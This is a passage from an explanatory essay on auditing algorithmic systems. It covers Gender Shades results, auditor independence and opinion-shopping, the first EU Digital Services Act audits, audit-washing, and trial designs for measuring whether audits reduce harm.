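| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% |
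| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% |

The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions of their software, and all improved a great deal. Amazon and Kairos, which it had not named, performed worse in 2018 than any of the three, which suggests that being named made a difference. But nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have done in 2017. If their error rates had been 50% then, they would have improved about as much as the others without any public criticism. The three named companies may also have been working on better versions already.

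The companies also knew what kind of test to expect. Official portraits are well lit and face the camera, and software that handles them well may still fail on a dim photograph, so a fall in errors on one set of pictures does not establish an equal fall in harm. An accuracy test also does not examine the embedded value judgement that software should guess people's gender from their faces at all. Microsoft withdrew its gender-guessing feature from general use in 2022.

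*Gender Shades* had several advantages over a New York bias audit. The researchers chose the targets, anyone could understand the result, and no company could stop them from publishing it. They could also repeat the test without permission, which is how we know that the errors fell.

### What auditors say about their work

Most auditors have less freedom. *Audit Cards* (2025) draws on interviews with ten people who design, run or study evaluations of AI models. They said outside auditors see private models only if the company agrees, and that people judge auditors mainly by reputation. Several said a company's wish to release a product quickly can conflict with the time an audit needs. *Access Denied* (2025) describes how the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch abandoned an investigation of Instagram's algorithms under pressure from the company.

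*Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) draws on interviews with 35 people who do audits or build audit tools, and on a catalogue of 390 such tools. Many of the tools help auditors measure a system's performance against a standard. Auditors had less help discovering harms or getting anyone to act on their findings. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, mostly in North America, so other auditors may report different problems.

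Internal auditors get better access, but *AI auditing* notes that they may still struggle to persuade their own managers to act. Standards are also weak. In Davis and colleagues' review of audits of whole AI systems, more than half of the documents didn't specify who the auditor should be, and most of the audits had no independent outsider.

Casper and colleagues warn that companies may also "opinion-shop" for a lenient auditor. Suppose each auditor has a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw. A company that quietly commissions three independent audits then has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one clean report, and may publish only that one. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes standard contract terms to prevent this, and waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. Requiring companies to register every audit before it starts would also help, because outsiders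 could then see how many were never published.

### The first Digital Services Act audits

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly audits of the largest platforms, which have hired firms such as KPMG, EY and Deloitte to do them, according to Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues (2025) in *Doing Audits Right?* Under the Act's text, quoted in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), auditors must give an opinion that is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", they must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. New York's law does not require auditors to recommend measures or a timetable.

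In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared how auditors checked three sets of rules in the first published audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. The rules covered advertising to children, advertising based on sensitive data, and explaining recommendations to users. The auditors handled the same rules in quite different ways, and often with little technical depth.

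The firms worked under ISAE 3000, the general assurance standard, using methods from financial auditing. They read policies, interviewed managers and checked that a control worked on the day they looked at it. These methods are reasonable for a payroll system, which will probably do the same thing tomorrow, but a recommender system responds differently to each user and keeps changing. Earlier researchers had found that TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with "You commented on similar videos", although those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor could have caught this by using a test account, but not by only confirming that TikTok displays explanations.

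An audit's findings also depend on whether it samples posts before or after a platform's moderators have acted, a distinction made by Sekwenz and colleagues. Suppose moderators remove 90 of 100 illegal posts and wrongly remove 50 legal ones. An auditor who samples only posts that are still visible can find some of the ten remaining illegal posts, but none of the 50 legal posts that were wrongly removed.

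Solarova and colleagues recommend simulated accounts, a method their own field specialises in, and studied only four platforms in the first round of audits. Some of the inconsistency also comes from the law, which never defines phrases such as "plain and intelligible language". It is also unclear how much regulators depend on these reports, since the European Commission opened its case against X in December 2023, about a year before the first audits came out.

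### Audit-washing and the case for imperfect audits

Critics use the term *audit-washing* for audits that lend a system credibility without examining it properly. The German Marshall Fund argues that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst excuses the harm it was meant to prevent. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026) extends the argument to software that crime laboratories use to interpret mixed DNA samples. An audit of this software can meet the official standard and still be inadequate.

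A weak audit can leave people worse off than no audit. Suppose half of all hiring tools are seriously biased, and an audit passes 95% of the sound tools and 60% of the biased ones. Then 39% of the tools that pass are biased. A buyer who knew this would stay cautious, but one who took a pass as proof that the tool was sound might stop checking it and let it reject applicants without supervision.

Even a tough audit can have little effect if the company doesn't act on its findings. In 2018 Facebook commissioned outside lawyers to conduct a civil rights audit of the company. In their 89-page final report, published in 2020, they called some of its decisions significant setbacks for civil rights. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them, and nothing obliged the company to keep that promise.

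Defenders of weak audit laws reply that auditing has to start somewhere. The German Marshall Fund, despite its warnings, compares AI audits to the financial audits that changed how companies worked in the twentieth century. *Null Compliance* notes that New York's law has created a market for auditors and a place to try out methods. The law also produced the documents in which researchers and the Comptroller found many faults. Almost no such documents existed before 2023.

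If this reply is right, audits should get better with practice. Gerchick and colleagues found little sign of that in the law's second year. Only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 were followed by a new report in 2024, and almost all of the new reports used the same auditor and the same type of data as before. One year is a short time to judge by, but auditors have little reason to improve while the enforcing department overlooks most of the faults.

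### How to find out whether audits reduce harm

None of this evidence shows how many applicants got a fairer decision because of an audit. To measure that, researchers need to know what would have happened without one.

The most convincing method is a randomised trial. A regulator could require audits from a random half of similar employers and, a year later, have a separate team send matched résumés to both halves. The team should not use the ratios from the audits themselves, because employers may have learned to improve those without changing anything else. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of employers whose tools fail the later test in the two halves, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold requires about

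*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

employers in each half. If audits cut the share from 30% to 20%, that is about 290 in each half. Gerchick and colleagues found only 44 audit reports in the law's first 16 months.

Where a trial isn't possible, a government could phase in a law by industry, and researchers could compare the change in industries that already have it with the change in those still waiting. This works only if the two groups would have followed similar trends without the law. Raji and Buolamwini could have made this kind of comparison between companies if someone had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017. Researchers could also compare companies just above and just below a legal size limit, such as the Digital Services Act's 45 million users, but so few platforms are near that limit that only a very large effect would be detectable.

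Researchers in other fields have run trials to test whether audits change behaviour. Benjamin Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) covers more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages were told that government auditors would certainly check their project, when the usual chance was about 4%. This cut the share of spending that went missing by about eight percentage points.

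Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy for auditors' dependence on their clients in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and those auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of their readings. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate reports. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers changed these rules together, so they couldn't tell how much each one contributed.
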